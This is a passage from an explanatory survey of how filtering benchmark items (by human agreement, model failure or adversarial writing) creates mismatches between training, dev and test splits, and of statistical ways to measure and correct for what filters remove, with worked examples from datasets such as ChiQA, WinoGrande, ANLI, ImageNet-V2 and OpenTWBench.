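Each stricter threshold made the model worse, even though every test line had perfect human agreement. Making the training lines more like the test lines evidently did not make up for the lost data. Tarride and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little to learn from, or that it may have needed the challenging lines that were removed. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues with SNLI, they did not train on random subsets of the same sizes, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

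Keeping the disputed lines and using all their transcriptions worked better. The CER fell to 4.34% when the researchers included every human, automatic and consensus version of a line as a separate training example. These comparisons all use the easy test lines, so the differences could be larger or smaller on ordinary lines.

### Relabeling the test items instead of removing them

Checking only the test items can create a mismatch even if the builder keeps almost all of them, because the checkers may apply a different standard. *ChiQA* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2022) presents a Chinese test built from questions people typed into a search engine. A model is given a question and an image and must label whether the image answers the question fully (2), partly (1) or not at all (0).

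To build the test split, Wang and colleagues drew 2,500 samples at random from the labeled data and had crowdworkers label them again. If the old and new labels differed, experts decided. The final labels were distributed as follows:

| Label | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (full answer) | 18% | 15% |
| 1 (partial answer) | 37% | 29% |
| 0 (no answer) | 45% | 56% |

With more than 12,000 test pairs, a difference of 11 points is far too large to be due to chance. The test split ended up with 2,362 questions, so 138 of the original samples are missing, but their absence can't explain the difference either. Even if they were questions with about five images each, and all of those pairs had scored 1 or 2, the share of zeros would still have been about 53%. The most likely explanation is that the relabeling was stricter than the original labeling. Experts had also checked the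 training labels, but they looked at only a fifth of each batch and accepted the batch if at least 90% of the labels were right.

A model that learned the training standard perfectly would therefore give too many images a 1 or 2 and lose points. The shift also raises the baseline, because a program that always answers 0 would be right on 45% of the training pairs but 56% of the test pairs. The best model in the study, which also received the text extracted from each image, reached 66%, only 10 points above that baseline.

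Wang and colleagues took their dev items from the training data without relabeling them. A developer who uses these items to choose between two models will favor the one that better imitates the original labelers, which may not be the one that does better on the test.

ChiQA also shows how to filter for difficulty without creating a mismatch. After labeling a first batch, the builders trained a model on it and then preferred new items for which the model's predictions were uncertain. They did this before drawing the test sample, so the preference for hard items affected both the training and test sets.

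### WinoGrande's filtered test and unfiltered training data

Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande with AFLite before splitting it, which gave 9,248 training, 1,267 dev and 1,767 test items. They then added the roughly 31,700 deleted items back to the training split. More than three quarters of the 40,938 items in the full training split are therefore items that AFLite had removed as too predictable, while the dev and test splits contain none.

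The extra items made a large difference to RoBERTa, where random choice would score 50%:

| Training data | RoBERTa's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9,248 filtered items | about 50% |
| 640 items from the full training split | 58.6% |
| 2,558 items from the full training split | 67.6% |
| 10,234 items from the full training split | 74.7% |
| All 40,938 items | 79.1% |

The smaller number of filtered items can't explain the chance-level result, because a similar number of items from the full split brought RoBERTa to nearly 75%. Even 640 items from the full split were more useful than 9,248 filtered ones.

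This result partly reflects AFLite's purpose, which is to leave a set in which learning from some items helps as little as possible with the rest. But RoBERTa evidently learned something from the deleted items that also worked on the filtered test. Either it learned some common sense as well as shortcuts, or some of the shortcuts still work on test items that AFLite did not remove.

Sakaguchi and colleagues mention the chance-level result only in a footnote, without details of the training runs. Large models of that period sometimes failed to learn anything from small, difficult training sets, so the result could also reflect a failed run. RoBERTa did learn from filtered SNLI, but that dataset had ten times as many items.

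RoBERTa scored 79.1% on hard items after training on mostly easy ones, so the score measures how well it generalized to harder cases. It doesn't measure how well RoBERTa would do on an ordinary sample of the workers' sentences or after training on filtered data.

### Splits made from questions that fool a model

Benchmarks whose writers try to fool a model can have the same kind of mismatch. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by giving each writer a passage and a label and asking for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. Writers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got an item wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties.

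The dev and test splits contain only items that the model got wrong and people confirmed. The training split also contains items that the model got right, which nobody checked. About 9.5% of the items were confirmed model errors, and many of those went into the dev and test splits. If this rate applies to the published data, roughly 6% of the 162,865 training items are confirmed model errors.

When Nie and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of confirmed errors and unchecked items, the confirmed errors were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on unchecked items did no better than chance. The confirmed items have cleaner labels and also resemble the test items more closely, and the experiment does not show which difference matters more.

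Training on items that resemble the test can teach a model the test's annotation artifacts, so it is not always an advantage for the benchmark. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI without the premises scored 33%, 29% and 32% on ANLI's three rounds, which is about chance. After training that included ANLI, still without premises, it scored 50%, 46% and 43%. With the premises it scored 74%, 49% and 44%, so the premises added only three points in the second round and one in the third. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the test items are extremely difficult. It also means that much of RoBERTa's gain from the ANLI training data in those two rounds could have come from patterns in the hypotheses.

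Some writers' items were deliberately kept only in ANLI's test split, so a model can't learn those writers' habits in training. Before training on any ANLI data, RoBERTa scored about the same on these items (31.4%) as on the whole test (31.1%). After training, it scored 49.7% on these items and 53.7% on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but BERT and XLNet, another language model, also scored 3 to 5 points lower on these items than on the whole test after training on ANLI. This suggests a small part of the improvement came from learning how particular people write.

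AdversarialQA's splits are more alike. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) accepted a question about a passage in any of the three splits only if the model's answer overlapped too little with the writer's to count as correct. But they checked only the dev and test questions for answerability. Three more people answered each question, and it stayed if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. Between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, with the lowest rate for the set written to fool RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models used. Probably 12% to 17% of the training questions are therefore of the kind that the check removed.

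Some of those questions are faulty and some are just hard, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the check inevitably discards valid ones. The check is fairly lenient, since a question that each of the three checkers has only a 30% chance of answering correctly still passes 66% of the time. But it also raises the human score, which comes from one randomly chosen checker per question. On the test written to fool RoBERTa, people matched the writer's answer exactly 58.7% of the time. They would have scored lower if the test had kept the questions that all three checkers failed.

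### Choosing between models on a filtered dev set

Developers make choices based on dev scores, so the mix of items in the dev split affects the final model as well as the reported score. In the Belfort study, for example, training stopped after 50 passes through the data without improvement on the dev lines. A dev split with no very short lines can't show whether more training would have helped with them.

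A filtered dev split can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose, as an invented example, that model X answers 95% of easy items and 60% of hard items correctly, while model Y answers 90% and 70%. In normal use, 80% of items are easy, so X is better, at 88% compared with 86%. If only 20% of the items in the dev split are easy after filtering, Y scores 74% and X scores 67%. The developer chooses Y, and a test split filtered the same way seems to confirm the choice.

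Y is the right choice if failures on hard items matter much more than other failures in the model's intended use, but the developer should make that choice deliberately. If the filter affected only the test split, X would score higher on the dev split and Y on the test split, and the developer might wrongly conclude that X had overfit the dev items.

### Misreading the gap between two scores

A drop from the training score to the test score is the usual sign that a model has memorized its training data instead of learning something general. When the splits have different mixes of items, the drop has two parts:

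training score − test score = (training score − score on new items of the same kind) + (score on new items of the same kind − test score)

Only the first bracketed part measures memorization. The rest comes from the change in items or labels and can be negative. In the Belfort study, the model's CER was 4.7 points higher on test lines than on training lines with the random split, and 3.2 points lower with the agreement-based split. If memorization had the same effect in both cases, easier lines and cleaner labels lowered the test error rate by about 7.8 points relative to the training lines, more than offsetting that effect.

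The same problem affects comparisons between an old test and a new one. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected the photos in ImageNet-V2 to find out whether image classifiers had adapted too closely to ImageNet's original test images. They followed the original procedure, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the human votes used to select images.

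The votes measured an image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the labeled object. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for models too, so Recht and colleagues matched the two sets on this measure. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photos had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photos would come from that range.

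But each image had only about ten votes, and the new candidates came straight from a photo-sharing site, where good examples are rarer than in ImageNet. A new photo with a frequency of 0.75 is therefore more likely than an ImageNet photo with the same frequency to be a poorer example that scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. After ten flips, these coins look the same as two-headed ones, but more flips would reveal the difference.

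They also derived the size of the effect in a simplified model, in which the candidates' true frequencies follow a common bell-like distribution with parameters α and β, and ImageNet's follow a slightly higher one. With *n* votes per image, a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the new set has the intended distribution, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, the intended share is 71% with ten votes and 91% with 40. More votes shrink the bias but never remove it completely.

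To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed the images from both sets to 40 new workers each. In the original votes, the average selection frequency had been 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2. In the new ones, it was 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new set had gone from slightly easier to clearly harder. The researchers then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the true frequencies matched:

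| Method | Estimated drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 11.7 points |
| Matching with 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| Adding a standard correction for small samples | 4.6 points |
| Modeling the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

The new workers had better pay and had to meet stricter requirements, which probably explains why both averages rose. The researchers also found the bias in the original votes, so it does not depend on that change. When they selected images using five votes and checked them against the other votes, the first five had overestimated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points. The exact size of the remaining drop, 3.6 points, depends on the statistical model, and that drop could come from overfitting, other differences between the photos, or noise that the model leaves out. Still, most of the original 11.7-point drop came from the choice of images rather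 than from a failure of the classifiers.

Human votes can make two splits differ when the splits come from pools of different quality. Even with the same minimum agreement, more bad items pass by chance from the poorer pool. A builder can avoid this by drawing all the splits from one pool after the vote, which spreads those items evenly among them.

### Should the training data be hard too?

If the test contains only hard items, a builder could make the training items hard as well so that the two sets match. This often raises scores on the hard test, but it may make the model worse at other things.

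*Beat the AI* found that models trained on questions written to fool a model also did well on ordinary questions, although they did progressively worse as the model being fooled got stronger. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes a study that randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or in the standard way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on most other datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 of these other datasets when trained on standard questions. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between datasets that different people wrote for different purposes.

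A recent translation study had more success with hard training items. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, wanted a model to follow a glossary, a list of terms that the translation must use. Spanish-speaking programmers say "pull request", for example, but a model may translate the phrase into Spanish unless the glossary tells it not to. The researchers called a training example hard if their earlier model, working without the glossary, had missed at least one of the required terms. They trained six versions of a model on 76,000 glossary examples each, along with the same set of other translation tasks, and changed only the share of hard examples:

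| Hard examples | Required terms translated correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 88.5% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| All | 89.9% |

Switching from all-easy to all-hard data gave a large gain of 11 points without lowering general translation quality. A plausible reason is that a model can learn an example without using the glossary if it would have chosen the right terms anyway.

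The evidence that filtering is better than a random sample is weaker. Liao and Melero report a statistically significant gain of 1.3 points, but their significance test accounts only for the choice of test sentences. The random sample and the 50% mixture contain almost the same share of hard examples, yet their scores differ by 2.2 points. Because the study used only one training run per mixture, differences of one or two points could come from the particular examples or from chance in training. The study also covers only one source of glossary examples and three language pairs.

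The two studies are compatible. The translation test measures whether a model follows the glossary, and easy examples give a model little practice at that. Most of the other question-answering datasets contain ordinary questions, so training on ordinary questions is good practice for them. The training split is there to improve the model at its task, so it doesn't need the same mix of examples as the test. But if the mix is different, a score shows what a model can do after that particular training, and the builder should say how the splits differ.

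### Benchmarks with only a test set

Most of the 445 benchmarks in the 2025 review have only a test set, and researchers can use other benchmarks this way too. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that WinoGrande is good for testing models but that nobody should train on it. They reason that no training split could teach all the facts about the everyday world, so a model should already have common sense and use training examples only to learn the format. A model trained on 40,938 items may owe part of its score to what it learned from them.

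Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models without any training on the task. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that decides the answer. For example, the model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ...". It got credit only if it was right on both sentences of a pair. BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, all performed at chance. In the usual format, after training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa got 71% of the WinoGrande dev sentences right, and both sentences of a pair 58% of the time. The new format may have been harder for these models, so the comparison doesn't prove that all of their earlier success came from the training split.

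When a benchmark has no training split, the mismatch that matters is between its filtered test items and real use. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has no training split and contains mostly short, well-described fixes, which differ from an engineer's normal work.

Collecting items from real users doesn't remove this mismatch if the builder then filters the items. ChiQA began with more than 75,000 real search queries and ended with about 43,000 questions. The questions that annotators rejected included ones that were ambiguous, hard to understand or based on a false assumption, such as which plants grow on the moon besides laurel trees. A search engine still has to respond to such questions, but a ChiQA score doesn't measure how well a model handles them.

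The Belfort archive has a similar problem, even with the random split. Its model will have to read all 18,500 pages, but the volunteers skipped 9% of the sampled pages and left many difficult lines blank. The 5.57% and 10.54% error rates therefore exclude the lines that nobody transcribed.

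## Measuring and correcting for what a filter removed

Nobody can measure how well the Belfort model reads the lines that volunteers left blank. But most benchmark builders start with a full pool and can compare it with what is left after filtering.

### Comparing the pool before and after

The simplest audit counts the items of each kind before and after the filter. Useful properties to compare are length, topic, gold label and difficulty, which a builder can estimate from models' success rates. The share of each kind changes as follows:

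share after = share before × (retention rate of that kind / retention rate of all items)

A filter that removes few items overall can remove two kinds of item at very different rates without changing their shares of the benchmark much, so a builder should report each kind's retention rate as well as its share.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, built a test of how language models assign responsibility and blame. Each question describes something that went wrong and asks the model to rate one person's responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or none. The team had two social psychologists independently answer 8,800 questions, then dropped the 1,161 on which the two disagreed. Some questions use stories based on classic psychology research, and others use rewritten Reddit posts. The filter removed 11% of the research-based questions and 17%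 of the Reddit ones, but the research-based share of the test rose only from 60.7% to 62.5%.

The mix of labels changed more. These are the figures for blame in the research-based stories:

| Label | Questions before | Questions after | Retention rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 95% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 75% | 27.4% | 23.5% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 86% | 27.8% | 27.3% |
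| No | 612 | 592 | 97% | 22.9% | 25.3% |

The retention rates are approximate because the "before" counts include only one label per question, although a disputed question has two. Still, the filter removed about a quarter of the "medium" questions and only 3% of the "no" ones. Careful people are most likely to disagree in the middle of a scale, and a model that recognizes only clear guilt and clear innocence will score better without those questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the broad composition stayed similar, but they note that such checks can't recover the disagreements.

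Comparing one property at a time can also miss a change. Suppose a pool has 100 items for each combination of length (short or long) and label ("yes" or "no"). A filter that removes 80 short "yes" items and 80 long "no" items leaves half the items short and half labeled "yes", just as before. But 83% of the short items are now labeled "no", so the filter has created an annotation artifact. A builder can catch this by counting the items in each combination of properties.

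The audit matters more when the filter is strict. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of planning from images, required three reviewers to agree on each question and kept 699 of more than 2,500. A filter that removes over 70% of a pool can change its mix of questions far more than one that removes 13%.

### Publishing what was removed

Huang, Chen and colleagues (*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, 2026) collected 255,854 multiple-choice questions from fifteen years of Taiwan's national exams and published how many questions each filter removed. Reading the deleted questions helped them correct the filters. Two early versions of a filter meant to remove English-language questions had deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because the answer options contained English terms.

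Reading the questions a filter deleted can't reveal the bad ones it missed. Huang and colleagues used a filter that searched for phrases pointing to a missing figure, and it removed 6,113 questions. When they later reviewed all 148 subjects, they found another 2,180 questions that depended on missing material, mostly figures. These were concentrated in subjects that rely on images, including 277 in dentistry and 142 in diagnostic radiology. They withdrew these questions from scoring and included the list with the dataset, so anyone can check the decisions or calculate scores with the questions put back.

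Users can't repeat an audit if the builder releases only the items that passed the filter. HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments about which of two answers is better, was filtered for high disagreement before its release. According to *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the unfiltered set and the amount of work spent on the excluded judgments can no longer be recovered. For benchmarks filtered with models, Li recommends that builders name the models, state the exact filtering rule, including how it treats ties, and keep every model's result on every item.

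### Weighting by the inverse of the retention rate

A builder who knows the retention rates can correct a score by giving more weight to the kinds of item that the filter removed more often. Each surviving item gets the weight

w = 1 / r

where r is the retention rate of its kind. The corrected score is the total weight of the items answered correctly divided by the total weight of all surviving items.

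Suppose a pool is 70% easy and 30% hard, and a model scores 95% on the easy items and 60% on the hard ones. Its true score is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%. Three checkers who must agree unanimously keep 86% of the easy items and 34% of the hard ones, as in the earlier example:

| Kind | Share of pool | Retention rate | Share after the check | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 86% | 85.5% | 1.16 |
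| Hard | 30% | 34% | 14.5% | 2.94 |

The model now scores 89.9%. With the weights, each surviving hard item represents almost three from the pool, and the score returns to 84.5%. Weighting makes the score somewhat less precise because the result depends heavily on a few hard items. If the pool had 1,000 items, the 704 survivors would give a weighted score about as precise as one from 590 equally weighted items.

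OpenTWBench used this kind of weighting to make one model's score comparable with the others'. Qwen3.8-27B answered all 253,674 usable exam questions and scored 82.2%. The other models answered a sample of up to 150 questions per subject, which gave small subjects more influence. When Huang and colleagues weighted Qwen's subject scores to match the sample, its score fell to 80.1%. Without the correction, Qwen would have appeared to perform about as well as Google's gemma-4-31B, which scored 82.1% on the sample.

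That correction was safe because the builders had chosen the questions within each subject without regard to whether models could answer them. Most filters don't work this way. Suppose the hard items that pass the unanimous check are easier than the other hard items, and the model scores 75% on them instead of 60%. The weighted score is then 89.0%, still 4.5 points too high.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested weighting on a case where the true value was known. The study measured how often a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. The rate was 50.7% on all problems and about 58% on the ones the model solved. Weighting each solved problem by the inverse of the chance of solving a problem with that many steps lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, and a more flexible version gave 55.5%. Solved and unsolved problems evidently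 differed in ways that the number of steps did not capture.

The economist James Heckman's correction is meant for such unmeasured differences, but it usually needs a variable that affects which items are selected without affecting the scores. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the correction without such a variable to published benchmark results, where researchers choose which datasets to report. Eight of 13 fits failed, and the remaining estimates pointed in opposite directions for different tasks.

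### When no items of a kind are left

If the check removes every hard item, the retention rate r for hard items is zero and the weight 1/r is undefined. The model in the example scores 95% on the remaining items, but its true score could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it fails every hard item, to 96.5%, if it solves them all.

Li derived a break-even value for deciding whether such a gap could reverse a comparison. If model A leads model B by Δ points on the kept items, and the filter removed a share W of the pool, B is ahead on the full pool only if A's lead is smaller on the removed items by more than

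c* = Δ / W

With a lead of 4 points and 20% of the items removed, c* is 20 points, so B would have to lead by more than 16 points on the removed items. If the filter removed 95% of the pool, as KMMMU's did, c* is only 4.2 points, and B would need to lead by just over 0.2 points on the removed items.

Li tested this on WN18RR, a benchmark for predicting links between word meanings in the dictionary database WordNet. It leaves out 71,094 of the 112,199 meanings it could have included. Li scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks the correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On the included meanings, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.57 points. For ConvE to lead on the full set, the gap had to shift in its favor by more than 0.90 points on the excluded meanings. It shifted by 2.53 points, so ConvE led. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and it did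 not appear under a different scoring method.

The formula alone doesn't show how the models do on the removed items. To find out, a builder can take a random sample of them, have people check the labels, and run both models on the valid ones. If the models differ in correctness on 30% of the items, a sample of 200 measures the lead with a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to rule out a 16-point lead, but far too imprecise to rule out a 0.2-point lead. The builder can also use the sample to estimate how many of the removed items were valid, which matters most after human checking. To account for wrong labels that a filter keeps, a builder needs relabeled data like the data Guo used.

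### SMART filtering: keeping a random tenth

A builder can also avoid a retention rate of zero from the start. Gupta and colleagues' method, SMART filtering, keeps a random 10% of the questions that were easy for all seven of their models, to help detect future models that lose the ability to answer such questions.

Keeping a random tenth of the easy questions also makes weighting reliable. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are easy and the builder keeps 60 of them. Each kept question gets a weight of 10, so if a new model misses 3 of the 60, the best estimate is that it would miss about 30 of the 600. Because the builder chose the 60 at random, they differ from the deleted questions only by chance. Gupta and colleagues labeled the kept questions, so a tester could apply such weights, but the lower scores they report are unweighted.

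Besides leaving model rankings almost unchanged, the filter saves a great deal of computation, since the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to the number of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Correlation with Chatbot Arena before | After | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
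| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers is better. Gupta and colleagues take the higher correlations with these rankings as a sign that filtered scores reflect real use better, but the correlation rises clearly only for ARC.

SMART filtering deletes every question that the seven models can confidently answer from the options alone, about 4% of MMLU, rather than keeping a tenth of them, so weighting can't bring them back. Weighting also can't correct wrong gold labels. Gupta and colleagues tried and failed to remove these, and warn that filtering may increase their share.

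OpenTWBench's second test shows that if a builder keeps none of the easy questions, other models' scores on the rest don't reveal how many easy ones they would miss. From 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan, Huang and colleagues removed the 969 that seven models had all answered correctly. Anyone can calculate those seven models' scores on the full set from their scores on the remaining 1,696, because they got every removed question right. Qwen3.8-27B was not one of the seven and scored 59.0% on the remaining questions. If it had also answered all the removed questions correctly, it would have scored 73.9% on the full set. It actually scored 72.0%, so it missed about 50 of the removed questions. A random tenth of the removed questions would have included about five of those misses.

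### Comparing items of equal difficulty

Adversarial tests contain more hard items than the pools they come from, so a low score could mean a worse model or just a harder test. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate these by calculating accuracy at each level of difficulty. A model's overall score is

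score = Σ p(h) × a(h)

where p(h) is the share of items with difficulty h and a(h) is the model's accuracy on them. To estimate the score on the original test, a tester takes a(h) from the adversarial test and p(h) from the original one. This gives the same result as weighting by retention rates, but it also works when a builder has added hard items.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by how often a set of earlier models got it wrong, and sorted the images into five groups. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photos). They took a quarter of each dataset as the original set and built adversarial versions by adding the hardest images from the rest. They then trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and a simpler network on each version, and repeated everything 20 times.

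| Network and dataset | Hard images added | Adversarial test | Original test, measured | Original test, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | The hardest overall | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Simple, Fashion-MNIST | The hardest overall | 57.3% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | The hardest, equal numbers per class | 70.5% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| Simple, Fashion-MNIST | The hardest, equal numbers per class | 65.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |

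A convolutional network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images scored 77.1% on the original test, and the adversarially trained network scored only 0.4 points lower on the same test. The adversarially trained network's 69.1% in the first row is 8 points lower, but it comes from a different test.

The estimates in the last two rows are less accurate because the builders put equal numbers of each class in the test. In Fashion-MNIST, some kinds of clothing are much harder to recognize than others, so this balancing changed which hard images were in the test. The method requires the adversarial test's items at each difficulty level to be a random sample of the pool's items at that level. Questions that people write to fool a model don't meet this condition, so the method can't recover an ordinary score from a test like Adversarial NLI.

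Another version of the datasets also left out the easiest images, so the adversarial test had none in the easiest group. Networks trained on that version usually did worse on those images, and a tester who assumed near-perfect accuracy on them would have missed the decline.

Difficulty measured by models also goes out of date. Huang and colleagues chose their everyday questions in August 2026, when the filter models scored between 47% and 75% on them. By mid-October, 22 of 108 models had scored above that range, the best at 91.6%. Huang and colleagues published the difficulty of every question, so others can regroup the questions using newer models.

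Weighting also returns the mislabeled items in the hardest group to their original share of the test, but does not identify them.

### AdvScore: using people to separate hard items from poor ones

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, look for questions that skilled people answer correctly and models don't. Their measure, AdvScore, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that person or model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

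p = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ))

where β is skill, θ is difficulty, γ is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers, and σ turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Questions with the same success rate can have different values of γ. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the US state or the country, so whether someone gives the expected answer has little to do with skill, and γ is close to zero. "Who founded Tbilisi?" may be just as hard, but people who know more history get it right more often, so γ is high.

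The score of a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the estimated success rate of skilled people minus that of skilled models. The discount δ measures how much experts' success rates vary, and the bonus κ grows with γ. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

Sung and colleagues compared four benchmarks using 9,347 human responses and ten models from 2020 to 2024. AdvQA is their own, written with AdvScore as a guide and a reward for authors:

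| Benchmark | Margin μ | Discount δ | Bonus κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle were designed to be difficult for models, but models did better than people on both, and their scores have been negative since 2022. AdvQA leads partly because its builders used the same measure to collect its questions.

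AdvScore is better than screening for model failure at avoiding questions with wrong labels. If people and models both know the right answer but the gold label is wrong, both are marked wrong, and the margin between them is close to zero. But if people share the writer's mistake and models don't, only the models are marked wrong, and the question looks highly adversarial.

The discount is a weaker safeguard than it seems. It is largest when a question separates the best experts from the others, as a good hard question does. For an ambiguous question with γ near zero, every expert has an estimated chance of about 50% of answering correctly, so their chances barely vary and the discount is small. AdvScore still gives such a question a low score, but only because the margin is also near zero.

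A valid question that both people and models get wrong also has a margin near zero, so AdvScore can't help a builder find research-level problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses only models' answers and looks for questions whose results don't fit the models' estimated abilities. It flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as likely mislabeled. Experts would still have to check these, because an unusual question with a correct label can produce the same pattern.

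### Scoring against the full range of human answers

A builder can keep disputed items by replacing the gold label with the distribution of human answers. ChaosNLI does this for the pairs in the SNLI and MultiNLI dev splits whose majority label had only three of five votes. A stricter vote would delete such pairs. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes the collection of 100 new labels for each one.

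Suppose 62% of people choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. One model gives these labels probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and another gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. Both are correct by the majority label. A common measure of the difference between a model's probabilities p and the human shares h is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ h × ln(h / p)

which is zero for a perfect match. The first model gets 0.002 and the second 0.85, so the measure penalizes unjustified certainty. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that training on ChaosNLI's human shares instead of majority labels lowered the average divergence from 0.226 to 0.136. Accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.8%, so a test with single gold labels would have hidden most of the improvement.

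The main drawback is the cost of using many annotators per item. Most benchmarks collect labels from three to five. With five annotators, the estimate of a 62% share has a standard error of 22 points, compared with 5 points for 100 annotators. Kohli trained models on labels from fewer annotators and found that about ten per item were enough to get most of the improvement in divergence, but that learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

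*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets, such as ratings of toxic comments, to find how many ratings a test needs to tell two models apart. With 1,000 items, and scores based on the average distance from the mean human rating, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. Even that may be too few, because the simulation left out the habits of individual raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included them, the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

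A budget is sometimes better spent on more items than on more raters per item. Homan and colleagues found that adding items helped more than adding raters when models were scored only by which was closer on each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice.

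A builder can reduce the number of extra labels needed by collecting them only for disputed items. Yu and colleagues' 1,161 rejected questions have two labels each, and raising that to 25 would take about 26,700 more labels. Doing the same for all 8,800 questions would take more than 200,000.

Scoring models on how closely they match the distribution of human answers suits questions with several reasonable answers, such as how much someone is to blame. It works poorly for hard but valid items. If 70% of people make the same mistake on a question with one correct answer, a model that is sure of the correct answer scores worse than one that makes the same mistake. Someone with the right expertise still has to decide which disputed items have a single correct answer.
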